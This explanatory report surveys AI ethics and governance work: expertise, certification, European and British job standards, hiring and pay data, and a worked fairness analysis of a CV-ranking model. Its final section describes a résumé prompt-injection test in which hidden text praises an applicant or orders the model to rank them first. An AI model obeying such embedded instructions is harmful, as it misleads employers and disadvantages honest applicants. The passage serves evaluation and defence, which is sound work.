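Ratti doubts that anyone could have all the expertise expected of an AI ethicist. He borrows the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans's distinction between contributory and interactional expertise. Contributory expertise is enough knowledge to advance a field, for instance by publishing in its journals. Interactional expertise is enough to work usefully with the people who do. He then divides AI ethics into three kinds, which differ in the areas where they need each type of expertise.

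People who work on "ethics and AI" use values that society already holds to judge what a system does and what people use it for. They might argue that an employer shouldn't reject people because of a score that nobody can explain. They need to be able to contribute to law, philosophy or political theory, but only need to know enough about AI to hold a basic conversation. People who work on "ethics in AI" try to build values into the system through the choice of data, measurements and training methods. They need to be able to contribute to AI, understand how organisations work, and know enough ethics to talk to philosophers.

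"Ethics of AI" studies how a system and the human practices around it, such as medicine or teaching, change one another. Ratti's example is an American algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. It identified patients who needed extra care, using past medical spending as a stand-in for illness. Many Black patients had had less access to care, so less money had been spent on them, and the algorithm rated them as healthier than equally sick white patients. Nobody could have found this problem from the code alone, because it came from unequal access to care. This work requires applied ethics, philosophy of technology and social science, and more knowledge of AI than the first kind does.

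If Ratti is right, an employer who advertises for "an AI ethicist" is likely to hire someone unsuited to part of the job. A philosopher may be able to explain why the CV ranker is unfair but not know how to change it, while a machine-learning engineer may change it without being able to say why one measure of fairness is better than another.

Ratti also uses the distinction to defend ethical principles against the complaint that they are too vague to apply. He argues that principles resemble a constitution, from which a community has to work out its own detailed rules. This defence is reasonable, but somebody in the company still has to write those rules before the launch. He favours a division of labour in which general ethicists set the direction and technical ethicists carry it out. The technical ethicists must then persuade managers to accept limits that may reduce profits, so he counts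 knowledge of corporate life among their essential skills. He didn't use a formal method to search the literature, so his scheme shows how the jobs differ but not how many people do each one.

### Whether anyone can certify moral expertise

Hospital ethicists have argued for years about whether an exam can show that someone is good at ethics. Supporters of certification say it is meant to protect the public by distinguishing people who can do a defined job from people who can't. Bioethics Today's *One Letter Apart* compares two American credentials with nearly identical names, the HEC-C and the HCEC-C. An independent body accredits the programme behind the HEC-C, but the article identified no such accreditation for the HCEC-C. A hospital manager can check whether a credential is accredited without knowing any ethics, but nobody can yet make the same check on most people who call themselves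 AI ethicists.

Supporters can also cite *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, which surveyed 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries. The vast majority thought that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it. But philosophers have an obvious interest in that answer, and they disagreed about what the expertise consists of, which would make it hard to write an exam for it.

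Opponents of the idea of moral expertise argue that nobody can claim to be better than others at telling right from wrong, because moral theorists don't agree on what makes an action right. Evans and Colgrove (2022) argue more narrowly in *How to Spot a Usurper* that certifying hospital ethics consultants doesn't give them moral authority or show that they already had it. Philosophers interviewed for *Philosophers in research ethics committees* sat on such committees because of their knowledge of ethics, but said they didn't see themselves as ethics experts. They seemed to think that an expert would have to know what is right better than other people do. Still, they broadly agreed that their knowledge let them contribute something.

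The two sides are partly talking about different abilities. An examiner could test whether a candidate notices that the CV ranker's target reflects past recruiters' prejudices, knows which laws apply, and can run a meeting between an angry engineer and a worried lawyer, but couldn't test whether the candidate is right that the company should give up some accuracy for a more equal shortlist. A certificate in those testable skills would be useful as long as nobody took it as proof that the holder's ethical judgments are right.

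That mistake would be easy to make, because a certified ethicist's opinion sounds more authoritative than an uncertified one's. Deciding what to test would also be difficult. Shea (2024), in *The Ethics of Clinical Ethics*, finds that "ethics" in hospitals mostly means the conventions the profession agrees on, and he objects that these leave vitally important moral questions unanswered. Examiners can at least mark an exam on agreed conventions. But AI ethics has less consensus, as the dispute over COMPAS shows, so its examiners would have to either leave out the hardest questions or take sides on them.

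There is also little evidence that training for the job improves the systems people build. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) describes a course that teaches participants to identify ethical issues, match them to requirements, choose measures and notice where values conflict. The pilot sessions tested whether the materials were usable and coherent. The paper leaves to future work the question of whether participants later handle ethical problems better.

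### Two official definitions of the job

A European standard now covers the profession. Alessio Tartaro worked on the proposal for it as a doctoral candidate at the University of Sassari. In StandICT.eu's *Alessio Tartaro*, a profile of that project, he pointed out that existing standards described how to consider ethics when developing a product, but none covered the abilities of the people who were supposed to do it. Enrico Panai, president of the Association of AI Ethicists, argued in StandICT.eu's *Enrico Panai* that this gap made organisations hesitate to take up AI ethics. He may be right, but his members also stand to gain if employers want a recognised profession.

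The European standard EN 18274:2026 specifies the knowledge, skills and attitudes that AI ethicists need, including a strong understanding of European values and fundamental rights. It has been valid in Estonia since 17 August 2026, according to *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2026), the entry for it from EVS, the national standards body. EVS lists no related EU directive or regulation, so employing an ethicist who meets the standard wouldn't in itself show that a company complies with the AI Act.

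*Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025), a draft from the European standards committee CEN, lists 11 competences. Five concern governance, such as training colleagues and telling ethical concerns apart from legal ones. The other six concern the AI system itself and include impact assessment, ethics-based auditing, ethical reasoning and mediation. Ethicists must show that they can carry out the tasks and prove their knowledge through experience as well as educational or professional qualifications. The draft sets no levels of proficiency, although CEN intended it as a basis for certification. It dates from September 2025, and the final text may differ.

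CEN responds to the dispute over moral expertise by treating AI ethicists primarily as advisers, not judges of what is right. It assigns moral deliberation to an internal committee and the final decision to the organisation's leaders. This avoids certifying anyone's moral authority, but advice and judgement are hard to separate. The ethicists' role in the same draft includes weighing and prioritising competing values, and an executive short of time will probably accept their ranking.

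The draft is less clear about independence. An ethicist's contract must guarantee the independence she needs, but her employer keeps complete discretion over what her job includes. She must also keep her employer's information strictly confidential, while the draft only recommends whistleblower protections. These clauses would give limited help to an ethicist who found that her employer had hidden a bad test result.

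The British government's description is more practical. Government Digital and Data's *Data and artificial intelligence ethicist*, part of a guide to digital jobs in the civil service, defines the job as giving advice, helping teams adopt good practice, raising awareness and mediating between parts of the organisation. It names no degree or certificate, but lists ten skills, each graded "awareness", "working", "practitioner" or "expert".

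A new ethicist needs practitioner level in only one of these skills, "applied empathy and inclusivity", which means including the views of underrepresented groups and working out how a system will affect different people. She needs only awareness of the social sciences, which here include philosophy, economics and anthropology. A lead ethicist must be an expert in empathy and in communicating about ethics, and be able to answer difficult questions about how complex products are built. The requirements barely mention moral theory, which comes first among Cocchiaro and colleagues' ten areas. Someone with a sociology degree and good listening skills could therefore qualify for the British post but struggle to meet the European standard, which requires knowledge of normative ethics.

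### Growth and cuts in 2025 and 2026

Little direct evidence shows whether employers added or cut AI ethics posts in these two years. The British guide offers some indirect signs of growth. When the government updated it on 28 August 2026, it added AI to the former "data ethicist" role and created two levels below the existing lead and head. A department would hardly need a junior grade if it employed only one ethicist. A year earlier, the government had also changed the usual grade of a lead from Grade 7 alone to either Grade 7 or the rank below, because it found people doing the job at those grades. So the work may be spreading while some of the people leading it are less senior. However, the levels don't show how many people are employed, since a department can describe four and fill only one.

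CSET's *AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* reports rapidly growing private-sector demand for people with expertise in ethics and governance, but its total combines the two fields. It also can't account for cuts, because companies don't post job adverts when they close an ethics team. In the best-known dismissal, Google parted with Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, in 2020, but one case is little evidence of what happens at the hundreds of companies that nobody reports on.

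Varying job titles make people who work in AI ethics harder to count. CEN's draft says an AI ethicist may also be called a responsible AI specialist or an AI ethics and compliance manager, but it treats "AI governance expert" as a related job with a different focus. If a company renames its AI ethicist an "AI governance expert" without changing her duties, a survey of job titles will record one fewer ethics post and one more governance post.

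## Who works in AI governance and compliance

AI governance has two workforces. People in public AI governance mostly work in government, think tanks, standards bodies and the policy teams of AI companies. People in organisational AI governance work in all kinds of organisations, and many were already looking after personal data when their employer made them responsible for AI as well.

### Public AI governance

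Think-tank researchers try to predict what a rule would do before lawmakers adopt it. A researcher might ask whether a computing threshold like the one in New York's RAISE Act will still cover the most dangerous models in three years, when developers may need less computing power to reach the same ability. Political scientists study whether rival states would keep to an agreement on AI, and economists estimate what a rule would cost and who would pay. Lawyers look for definitions that a company could exploit. Security specialists, some of them former officials, work on export controls, the theft of model weights and military uses.

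Few senior people trained for this work, which hardly existed when they were students. Jason Matheny, an economist, ran a research agency for the American intelligence services before he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, in 2019. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, founded the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford and later moved to Google DeepMind.

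Officials draft the detailed rules, answer companies' questions about them and investigate breaches. The AI Act requires national authorities to have staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks and the relevant standards. No degree covers all of this, so an authority has to build a team. To inspect the CV ranker, it would need one person to judge whether the company tested the model properly and another to judge whether the results break the law.

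Standards writers work out details that the law leaves open. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy in a high-risk system, and a standard can set out how to measure accuracy and what to report. Few people do this work full time. Their employers, including universities, lend them to committees that may debate a text for years, and large companies can more easily spare staff for this than charities or small firms can.

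AI developers' own engineers also write standards. Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) and Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. The report describes how specialists in safety, security and data at Cohere, which builds AI models for businesses, help write guidance through the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and industry groups. Standards bodies need people who have worked on large models, but this also means a developer's staff help set tests that the developer may later have to pass.

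Policy staff at AI companies follow bills, meet officials and tell their colleagues what a new law will require. Cohere puts its lawyers and policy staff in the same team as engineers and product staff, so a policy adviser can easily ask the people who build the models whether a proposed test is possible. She may then know more about the test than the officials she meets. But unlike a think-tank researcher, she probably can't publish an argument against an amendment her company favours.

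Some people move between the two workforces. Ashley Casovan was director of data architecture and innovation for the Canadian government and then ran the Responsible AI Institute, according to IAPP's *What makes an AI governance professional*. She now heads the IAPP's AI Governance Center, whose work includes training and certifying people who govern AI inside organisations.

People who work in public AI governance are hard to count. The 2025 estimate of about 500 non-technical AI safety staff leaves out most standards writers and any official who works mainly on privacy or discrimination.

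### The jobs inside an organisation

An AI governance manager keeps the list of the organisation's AI systems, sends each project through a risk questionnaire and follows up on anything missing. With the CV ranker, she might find that the engineers rebuilt the model in March but last tested it for bias in January. The companies that Sentinella and colleagues studied often started a governance programme by hiring a manager from privacy or data management.

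Privacy counsel are lawyers who specialise in personal data. Employers tend to ask them about AI first, because most systems that make decisions about people use personal data. Compliance officers come from law, business or the industry they monitor. A compliance officer who has spent her career in a hospital will know the rules on patient records much better than she knows statistics.

Model risk staff, most of whom work in banks, test models that other people built. Many trained in statistics, mathematics or economics. In 2011, American bank regulators told banks that people who neither develop nor use a model should generally be the ones to validate it, so these staff were questioning the makers of credit-scoring models long before chatbots became common. They can often rerun an engineer's analysis, whereas a lawyer usually relies on a summary. Auditors tend to come from accounting or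 information technology. They take a sample of projects and check, for example, whether the manager who approved the CV ranker's bias review had seen the results.

The IAPP's *AI Governance Skills Framework*, written by Casovan and her colleagues and published in September 2026, sorts the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance (checking that a system meets its requirements). They used four years of IAPP surveys and public job profiles from January to July 2026 that explicitly asked for AI governance work. They concluded that the work doesn't belong to one person or role, and that product, legal, engineering and policy teams can duplicate one another's work if nobody divides it clearly.

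### What four million adverts show

The largest study of demand for these skills comes from CSET and Purdue University. Lucas Wiese and colleagues used 72 keywords to find 4,457,851 American job adverts for AI-related work from 2018 to 2023. They drew up lists of 30 ethics terms and 58 governance terms with help from earlier research, experts and OpenAI's GPT-4, then searched the adverts for them. Their early examples include fairness, privacy and bias for ethics, and compliance, risk management and oversight for governance. The search found 388,107 ethics adverts and 367,439 governance adverts, and 114,913 adverts contained both kinds of term.

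Only some of these jobs are for ethicists and governance managers. A bank looking for a data scientist with some knowledge of risk management could count as seeking governance skills, even if the job is almost entirely building models. Wiese and colleagues acknowledge that most of the adverts wouldn't have a title like "AI Governance Lead" and that they couldn't fully separate specialists from people who do a little of this work. Their figure of more than 100,000 such professionals sought each year therefore measures how widely employers ask for the skills, and the number of specialist posts must be much smaller.

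To compare the two groups, they calculated a location quotient for each type of skill. This is the share of ethics (or governance) adverts that mention the skill, divided by its share of all job adverts:

LQ = (k / n) / (P / N)

Here k of the n ethics adverts mention the skill, and P of all N adverts do. If 4% of ethics adverts mention a skill and 1% of all adverts do, the quotient is 4. Any value above 1 means the skill is more common in ethics adverts than in adverts overall.

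Ethics adverts stood out for combining skills in technology, research, strategy, management, policy and regulation. Governance adverts mentioned science and technical skills less and project management more, along with communication, leadership, operations and legal knowledge. Nearly 5% of all 2023 adverts for computer and information research scientists mentioned ethics skills, the highest share of any occupation, while financial specialists had the highest share for governance skills.

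The contrast between ethics and governance is more informative than either profile alone. Every advert in both groups was for AI-related work, so technical skills would look unusually common in a comparison with adverts for all jobs. A comparison with other AI adverts would have shown more clearly which skills ethics or governance work adds. The method is also partly circular, because legal skills are bound to score highly if the researchers pick adverts that mention privacy law.

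Demand for ethics and governance skills grew faster than demand for AI staff in general. The share of AI job adverts that listed these skills rose from around 6% in 2018 to around 10% in 2023. The total number of AI adverts nearly doubled by 2022 and then fell almost to its 2018 level, so the number listing these skills was probably about two-thirds higher in 2023 than in 2018. Demand was highest in finance and insurance, followed by the information sector, manufacturing, and professional, scientific and technical services. Finance probably came first because banks already had rules for checking models and staff to apply them. Even in the leading sectors, only about half a percent of all job adverts mentioned these skills.

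The data cover only the United States and end in 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act and before any of the American frontier AI laws, so they can't show how employers responded to those laws.

### Privacy jobs with AI added

For *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, a study of the privacy profession, Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026) collected 2,254 American job adverts from LinkedIn and Indeed between June and August 2025. They kept the 1,143 that had a relevant title and described privacy duties, excluding those that mentioned privacy only in standard legal wording.

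The most common title was Privacy Counsel, with 59 adverts, followed by Privacy Analyst with 48. Only 28 were for a Privacy Engineer. Employers asked for communication skills 1,030 times and collaboration 856 times, but only 96 adverts mentioned the programming language Python. Cloud computing was the main exception among technical skills, appearing in 599 adverts. Most employers wanted experience, and the largest group, 35%, asked for four to six years.

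Artificial intelligence came up in 51% of the adverts, and 68 job titles (about 6%) contained "AI". Some of these titles, such as "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance", show an employer adding AI to an existing job. The researchers used software to group the adverts by theme. Two themes centred on AI, one on monitoring models for risk and one on legal oversight of AI products, and together they covered less than 6% of the adverts. AI also appeared in other themes, including data governance, so it seems to be a small part of many kinds of privacy work.

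The 51% may overstate how many of these jobs involve governing AI, because a word search also picks up employers who promote their AI products or expect staff to use a chatbot. Yener and colleagues describe their counts as text matches and didn't measure how accurate the searches were. They also labelled one small theme "data stewardship", although its keywords, which include "fiduciary", "estate" and "insurance", suggest jobs managing family trusts.

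A more serious limit is that the sample came only from privacy jobs, so it excluded adverts for AI governance managers with no privacy duties. As Yener and colleagues acknowledge, the data can't show whether AI governance exists as a separate occupation. But they do show that by 2025 many employers expected privacy staff to know something about AI.

### Departments, bosses and team sizes

In spring 2024, the IAPP surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories about which departments handled AI governance in their organisations. Of these, 77% said their organisation was working on AI governance. Very few organisations had a separate department for it, and half had put it in privacy, legal and compliance, or ethics and compliance.

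| Department in charge of AI governance | Share of respondents | Most common boss of the senior AI governance employee |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% | General counsel (34%) |
| Legal and compliance | 22% | General counsel (56%) |
| IT | 17% | Chief information officer (43%) |
| Data governance | 10% | Chief executive (24%) |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% | General counsel or chief compliance officer (26% each) |
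| Security | 5% | Chief information security officer (29%) |

Across all departments, 23% of the senior AI governance employees reported to the general counsel (the head of the legal department), 17% to the chief executive and 14% to the chief information officer. The choice of department largely determines whether the person in charge reports to a lawyer or a technologist. That choice can depend on chance. At Randstad, a recruitment company whose AI raises the same issues as the CV ranker, the legal and data protection department noticed the legal implications in 2018 and brought in IT. The programme moved further from IT after a chief technology officer left.

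Most teams were small. Respondents expected their organisation to need an average of 9.8 people for AI governance over the next year, but a few very large companies raise that average, and 78% of respondents expected to need between one and ten. Some of these people would do the work alongside another job. Only 1.5% of respondents thought they would need no more staff, yet just 8% of organisations were recruiting an AI governance professional, compared with 38% of those with AI governance budgets above $5 million. Most organisations seem to have planned to fill the gap with people they already employed.

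Big companies can afford specialists. At Mastercard, privacy and data strategy staff worked together for almost five years before the company combined them in one AI governance programme in 2022. The core team now includes lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists. IBM expanded its privacy office into an Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology and placed compliance specialists in its business units. Randstad, which has no independent AI governance function, freed existing employees to do the work and later hired a few people with particular skills.

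The IAPP's sample is biased towards organisations like these, where privacy staff already matter. The association's next survey, reported in *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, 2025), went to its members, who are mainly people interested in privacy. A bank whose model risk team governs AI is less likely to appear in such a survey, and only 4% of respondents in 2024 said risk management was in charge. The true share of organisations that leave AI governance to privacy staff is probably below 22%.

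The same bias affects the advice that Sentinella and colleagues draw from the survey. They recommend putting privacy or ethics and compliance in charge of AI governance, partly because 67% of respondents felt confident of complying with the AI Act where privacy was in charge, and 74% where ethics and compliance was, compared with 36% where IT was. But respondents' confidence doesn't show whether their companies would comply. An IT manager who knows how many undocumented models the company runs could have good reason to be less confident than a privacy officer who doesn't know.

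### Pay

People who work in both privacy and AI governance earn more than those who work in only one. *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (Kanthasamy and Jones, 2025) surveyed more than 1,600 people in over 60 countries in March and April 2025. The median salary was $123,000 for privacy alone, $151,800 for AI governance alone and $169,700 for both. In the technology sector, the median was $205,000 for legal and compliance staff and $221,000 for technical AI governance staff. Regulators hiring people who can inspect models have to compete with these salaries.

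A privacy lawyer who took on AI wouldn't necessarily get a $46,700 rise. Employers may give AI work to their most senior privacy staff, who already earned more, and people who do both may be more likely to work for American technology companies. At the top, rank also affects pay more than duties do. Chief privacy officers had an average base salary of $280,000, compared with $190,000 for legal and compliance staff in AI governance, according to IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025).

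At least 77% of the respondents held an IAPP certificate, so the figures describe people connected to the association better than the whole workforce. Certificate holders generally earned more. Kanthasamy and Jones caution that the certificates may not be the cause, but they also suggest that employees with more qualifications tend to be more valuable to their organisations. The IAPP sells the certificates, and its survey can't separate their effect from that of experience or an employer willing to pay for training.

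### Certificates in AI governance

The best-known certificate for this work is the IAPP's Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP). In 2023, before it offered the exam, the IAPP published an outline of what candidates must know and planned to review it every six months. Frequent revision makes sense because the law changes so fast, but it also means a certificate can go out of date. Someone who passed early would not have studied the 2026 changes to the AI Act.

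Employers of privacy staff rarely asked for the AIGP, the IAPP's AI governance certificate, in 2025. It appeared 16 times in the 1,143 adverts that Yener and colleagues analysed, whereas the IAPP's main privacy certificate appeared 373 times. Employers may ask for the AIGP more often when hiring for dedicated AI governance posts, which the sample may have missed. Heather Domin, who runs responsible AI at the technology company HCLTech and holds the AIGP herself, told the IAPP that it makes candidates stand out whatever their background.

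Other bodies now offer their own credentials. ISACA, an association whose members include IT auditors and security specialists, is adding one in AI governance (Maundrill, 2026, *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*). An employer who asks for a privacy association's certificate may get someone good at interpreting a law, while one who asks for an audit association's certificate may get someone good at checking whether the records prove that anyone followed it.

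### A new profession or an added duty

The IAPP's *The time to professionalize AI governance is now* argues that AI governance should become a profession of its own. Relying on existing staff is only a partial solution, it says, because the risks are broad and the work needs people who understand them. People from privacy, cybersecurity, risk management and compliance could retrain to fill the gap quickly. The precedent is privacy, which was hardly a profession a few decades ago. IAPP membership grew from 30,000 in 2017 to more than 50,000 in 2019, while the GDPR was taking effect.

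SFIA, which publishes a skills framework for digital jobs, argues instead that AI governance applies established skills in governance, risk, quality, ethics and compliance to a new subject, and that not every role requires knowledge of data science. It also warns that new titles such as "AI governance lead" don't settle who is accountable for what. Both organisations stand to gain from their positions, because the IAPP can sell training to a new profession and SFIA's framework is more useful if existing skills cover the work.

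So far, the evidence suggests that AI governance is more an added duty than a new profession. In IAPP's *Privacy Governance Report*, 80% of respondents had taken on extra responsibilities, and 68% of that group, or about 54% of all respondents, had taken on AI governance. An earlier survey, cited in IAPP's *Professionalizing Organizational AI Governance Report*, found that more than half of the people designing an approach to AI governance were building on a privacy programme. More than 40% were using existing privacy assessments to manage AI risk. Casovan's finding that the work belongs to no single role also supports this view, even though it comes from an organisation that wants a new profession.

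There are signs of change at the top of large organisations and in official job descriptions. JD Supra's *The State of AI* reports that 38.5% of organisations in a 2026 survey of executives had a chief AI officer or equivalent, up from 33.1% a year earlier. Such an officer may have little to do with compliance, though. In the same survey, 85.5% of companies said their chief data officer concentrated on innovation and growth. The European standards bodies CEN-CENELEC (2026) drafted a catalogue of AI job profiles that is more than 400 pages long and includes criteria for adding roles. SFIA's *Illustrative levelled role archetypes for CWA 18398 AI Professional Role Profiles*, which matches the final profiles to SFIA's own skills, advises adapting them to each organisation rather than using them as fixed job descriptions.

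The comparison with privacy is imperfect because the GDPR requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, while the AI Act creates duties but no equivalent post. A company can divide those duties among a privacy lawyer, a risk manager and an engineer, and a small company almost certainly will. Demand for AI governance staff also depends on governments continuing to enforce their rules. IAPP's *Navigate* (2026), a survey of nearly 600 people who lead work in privacy, AI governance and related fields, lists governance becoming a lower political priority among the ten most important risks.

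AI governance is therefore a role, but it's an occupation mainly in large organisations that can pay someone to do it full time. Elsewhere, people do it alongside other work, and there may be fewer privacy staff to do it. The median privacy team shrank from eight people to five between 2025 and 2026, according to ISACA (2026), which surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals. The fall looks steep for one year, and some of it may reflect a different mix of respondents. But 47% said their team had too few technical staff, and 37% said the same of legal and compliance staff. When the CV ranker reaches such a team, its reviewer may be a lawyer with a full workload and no colleague who can check the engineers' tests.

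## How the working methods differ

A safety evaluator, an ethics researcher, a lawyer and the system's own engineer could each write a competent report on the same CV ranker and support a different decision, because they start from different questions and accept different evidence.

| | Main question | What counts as evidence | Finished work | Most feared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | What could the system do at its worst, and could someone make it do that? | Test scores, successful attacks, measurements inside the model | A paper, forum post or evaluation report, often with code | Passing a system that turns out to be dangerous |
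| Ethics researchers | Whom does the system harm, and who decided that this was acceptable? | Comparisons between groups, interviews, audits of systems in use | A paper, an audit, or advice to change or drop the project | Measuring the wrong thing and missing the harm |
| Lawyers and compliance staff | What does the law require, and can the organisation prove that it complied? | Statutes, rulings, contracts, dated records | A legal opinion, an impact assessment or a signed approval | A decision that nobody can justify afterwards |
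| Product engineers | Does it work well enough to ship? | Accuracy on held-back data, trials with users, failure logs | Working software that colleagues can maintain | Releasing something broken, or delaying a launch over a problem that wasn't real |

These are tendencies, and many people combine two of them. Lawyers and compliance staff also differ, because a lawyer can finish by concluding that something is "probably lawful", while a compliance officer needs a dated record that someone completed the check.

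The differences can turn an ordinary note into a quarrel. The engineer might write in the bug tracker that the model "discriminates against women", meaning that a number is too low. The lawyer sees an admission that a rejected applicant could use in court. If she asks him to reword it, he may think she is covering up the problem.

Research papers show some of the same differences. *Whose Safety?* compares 2,182 safety papers with 4,226 ethics papers from 2020 to 2025. Of the safety papers, 93.8% relied on automated metrics, 37.6% analysed the inside of a model, 21.4% designed attacks, about 1% studied people and 0.4% audited a system. But 68.5% of the ethics papers also relied on automated metrics, so ethics research differs less from safety research than its reputation suggests. Part of the gap probably comes from where people publish. About 97% of the safety papers appeared at machine-learning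 and language-processing conferences, where reviewers expect benchmarks, while many of the ethics papers appeared at specialist ethics conferences.

Borrowing each other's methods is difficult. The experts in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) agreed that the field needs more evidence of how AI affects people, and that purely technical studies often fail to measure what they claim to. They disagreed about which ways of studying people give valid evidence, partly because many of them didn't know those methods well. The two fields also check research differently. Safety researchers rely heavily on trust and reputation, so Navaie wants them to publish the materials outsiders need to test their claims.

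### Good accuracy from bad labels

Suppose the engineer trains the CV ranker on past recruiters' decisions, then tests it on held-back applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women. It shortlists 300 of the men and 210 of the women. The recruiters had shortlisted the same numbers, and 255 of the men and 180 of the women were on both lists.

The model shortlists 45 men whom the recruiters rejected and rejects 45 whom they picked. For women, both numbers are 30. That makes 150 disagreements among 2,000 applicants, or 92.5% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for a model that rejected everybody. Accuracy is 91% for men and 94% for women, so the engineer could honestly report that the model works well, and slightly better for women.

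The selection ratio gives a much less comfortable result:

(210 / 1,000) ÷ (300 / 1,000) = 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70

A woman's chance of reaching the shortlist is 70% of a man's, a ratio of 0.70. This is consistent with the accuracy figure, because accuracy compares the model's decisions with the recruiters', while the ratio compares women's chances with men's. A model that copied the recruiters perfectly would be 100% accurate and still have a ratio of 0.70.

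An ethics researcher would point out that the training labels record whom a recruiter picked, which may not be the same as who could do the job. Suppose the recruiters judged the men correctly but picked only 210 of the 300 women who could have done the job. Whenever the model rejects one of the other 90, the engineer's test counts the rejection as correct. If the model rejects all 90, it shortlists 255 of the 300 capable men (85%) and 180 of the 300 capable women (60%).

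The engineer can't find this in his held-back data, because it contains the same recruiters' decisions. The ethics researcher would need other evidence, which she could get by interviewing the recruiters or asking new assessors to mark a sample of CVs with the names removed. She might discover that the recruiters were fair and that the job advert had put off the best-qualified women. In that case, changing the labels would do little good.

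### The four-fifths guideline

If an employer uses the ranker to hire in the United States, its lawyer will probably notice that 0.70 is below 0.80. In 1978 the EEOC, which enforces federal employment discrimination law, and other federal agencies issued guidelines on how employers select staff. Under these guidelines, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". The ranker would have to shortlist 240 women to reach four-fifths, 30 more than it does.

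Many engineers mistakenly take the four-fifths ratio to be the legal definition of discrimination. American courts have generally treated it as a rule of thumb, so an employer can fall below it and win a discrimination case, or stay above it and lose. Raghavan, a computer scientist, and Kim, a law professor, explain the ratio's legal status in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*.

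One reason is that the ratio takes no account of how many people applied. If an employer hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, but one more woman and one fewer man would turn it into apparent discrimination against men. Courts therefore also look at statistical significance. A common test divides the gap between the two rates by the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce:

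z = (0.30 − 0.21) / √(0.255 × 0.745 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 4.6

Here 0.255 is the combined selection rate for men and women, and 0.745 is the rejection rate. If the ranker treated men and women alike, a gap this large would occur about four times in a million. With only 100 men and 100 women and the same rates, z would be about 1.5, and chance would produce such a gap about 14% of the time. A court that uses the usual 5% cutoff wouldn't call that significant.

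The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. In an example from Raghavan and Kim, an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants fails the four-fifths test, while one that hires 90% and 73% passes. The second employer's process disadvantages far more Black applicants.

A statistical gap is only the first step in a legal case. American disparate-impact law covers neutral-looking practices that disproportionately screen out a protected group. Once applicants show such a gap, the employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even if that defense succeeds, the applicants can still win by identifying a less discriminatory method that would meet the employer's needs, though few cases are won this way.

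The lawyer would ask what evidence connects the ranker's scores to performance in the job. The engineer's 92.5% doesn't help much, because it measures only the model's agreement with recruiters. The guidelines call for something like a study showing that people with higher scores did the work better. Evidence that supports using a test to pass or fail applicants may not be enough to justify ranking them, as this product does.

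She would also ask for records. The guidelines tell employers to keep figures on selection by race, sex and ethnic group. If an employer has no such figures and employs unusually few people from a group, the agencies may infer that its selection process is the cause. The guidelines also tell employers to look for equally valid methods with less adverse impact. An engineer who deletes the test results of rejected models to save storage may be deleting the company's best evidence that it looked for such methods.

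Trouble can also start when the engineer makes the ratio a target. Raghavan and Kim describe developers who remove the data that contributes to a gap, rebuild the model and repeat until it passes. Other methods automatically search for the most accurate model whose ratio doesn't fall below 0.8. Either way, the developer may never learn why the gap existed. The engineer could also lengthen the shortlist to include 30 more women, all near the bottom. If no more men were added, the ratio would be 0.80, but recruiters who read only the first ten names would still see the same people. A lawyer might also object that the engineer had chosen applicants by sex, which can itself be illegal.

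The EEOC may soon withdraw the guideline. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded on 9 June that the disparate-impact provisions of Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, are unconstitutional as the EEOC interprets and applies them. The Justice Department said the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its hiring guidelines for review. But Title VII hasn't changed, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims, as the National Law Review pointed out in July 2026. An employer could lose the official benchmark and still face most of the legal risk. The guideline never applied in the EU, where the AI Act imposes its own duties.

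### Hidden text in a CV

A safety evaluator would want to know what happens when an applicant tries to cheat. If the ranker uses a language model, the applicant could hide white text in the CV for the model to read. This is a form of prompt injection, in which outsiders insert text into a model's input to change what it does.

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, show how to test for it. They gave a language model ten invented CVs for an IT support job and asked it to rank them. Then they added one sentence to a CV and had the model rank the same pool again. They shuffled the order of the CVs in every round, because a model may favour whichever it reads first. The result they wanted was the average rank gain:

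average gain = (1/R) × Σ (rank without the text − rank with it)

R is the number of rounds, and a candidate who moves from seventh to third has a gain of 4. One test sentence praised the candidate, and another ordered the model to rank the candidate first.

When all ten CVs were equally good, praise lifted a candidate by 4.2 places in DeepSeek-V3.2's ranking but only 0.6 in GPT-4o-mini's. The order lifted a candidate by 4.1 places in DeepSeek-V3.2's ranking and 2.4 in GPT-4o-mini's. A candidate in the middle of ten can rise only four or five places, so DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked the cheating candidate at or near the top almost every time. The advantage shrank as more candidates cheated and nearly vanished once about 80% did.

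In a mixed pool, five candidates had ten years of experience and five had only five years. Baxi and colleagues conclude that cheating occasionally lets a weaker candidate overtake a stronger one. Their own figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 look worse, because cheating raised the less experienced candidates by an average of 6.5 places, enough to put them near the top of a list of ten. But they tested one type of job and two models that are now old, so the company would have to run the test on its own ranker. A careful evaluator would also rank an unchanged pool several times to see how much the order varies between runs.

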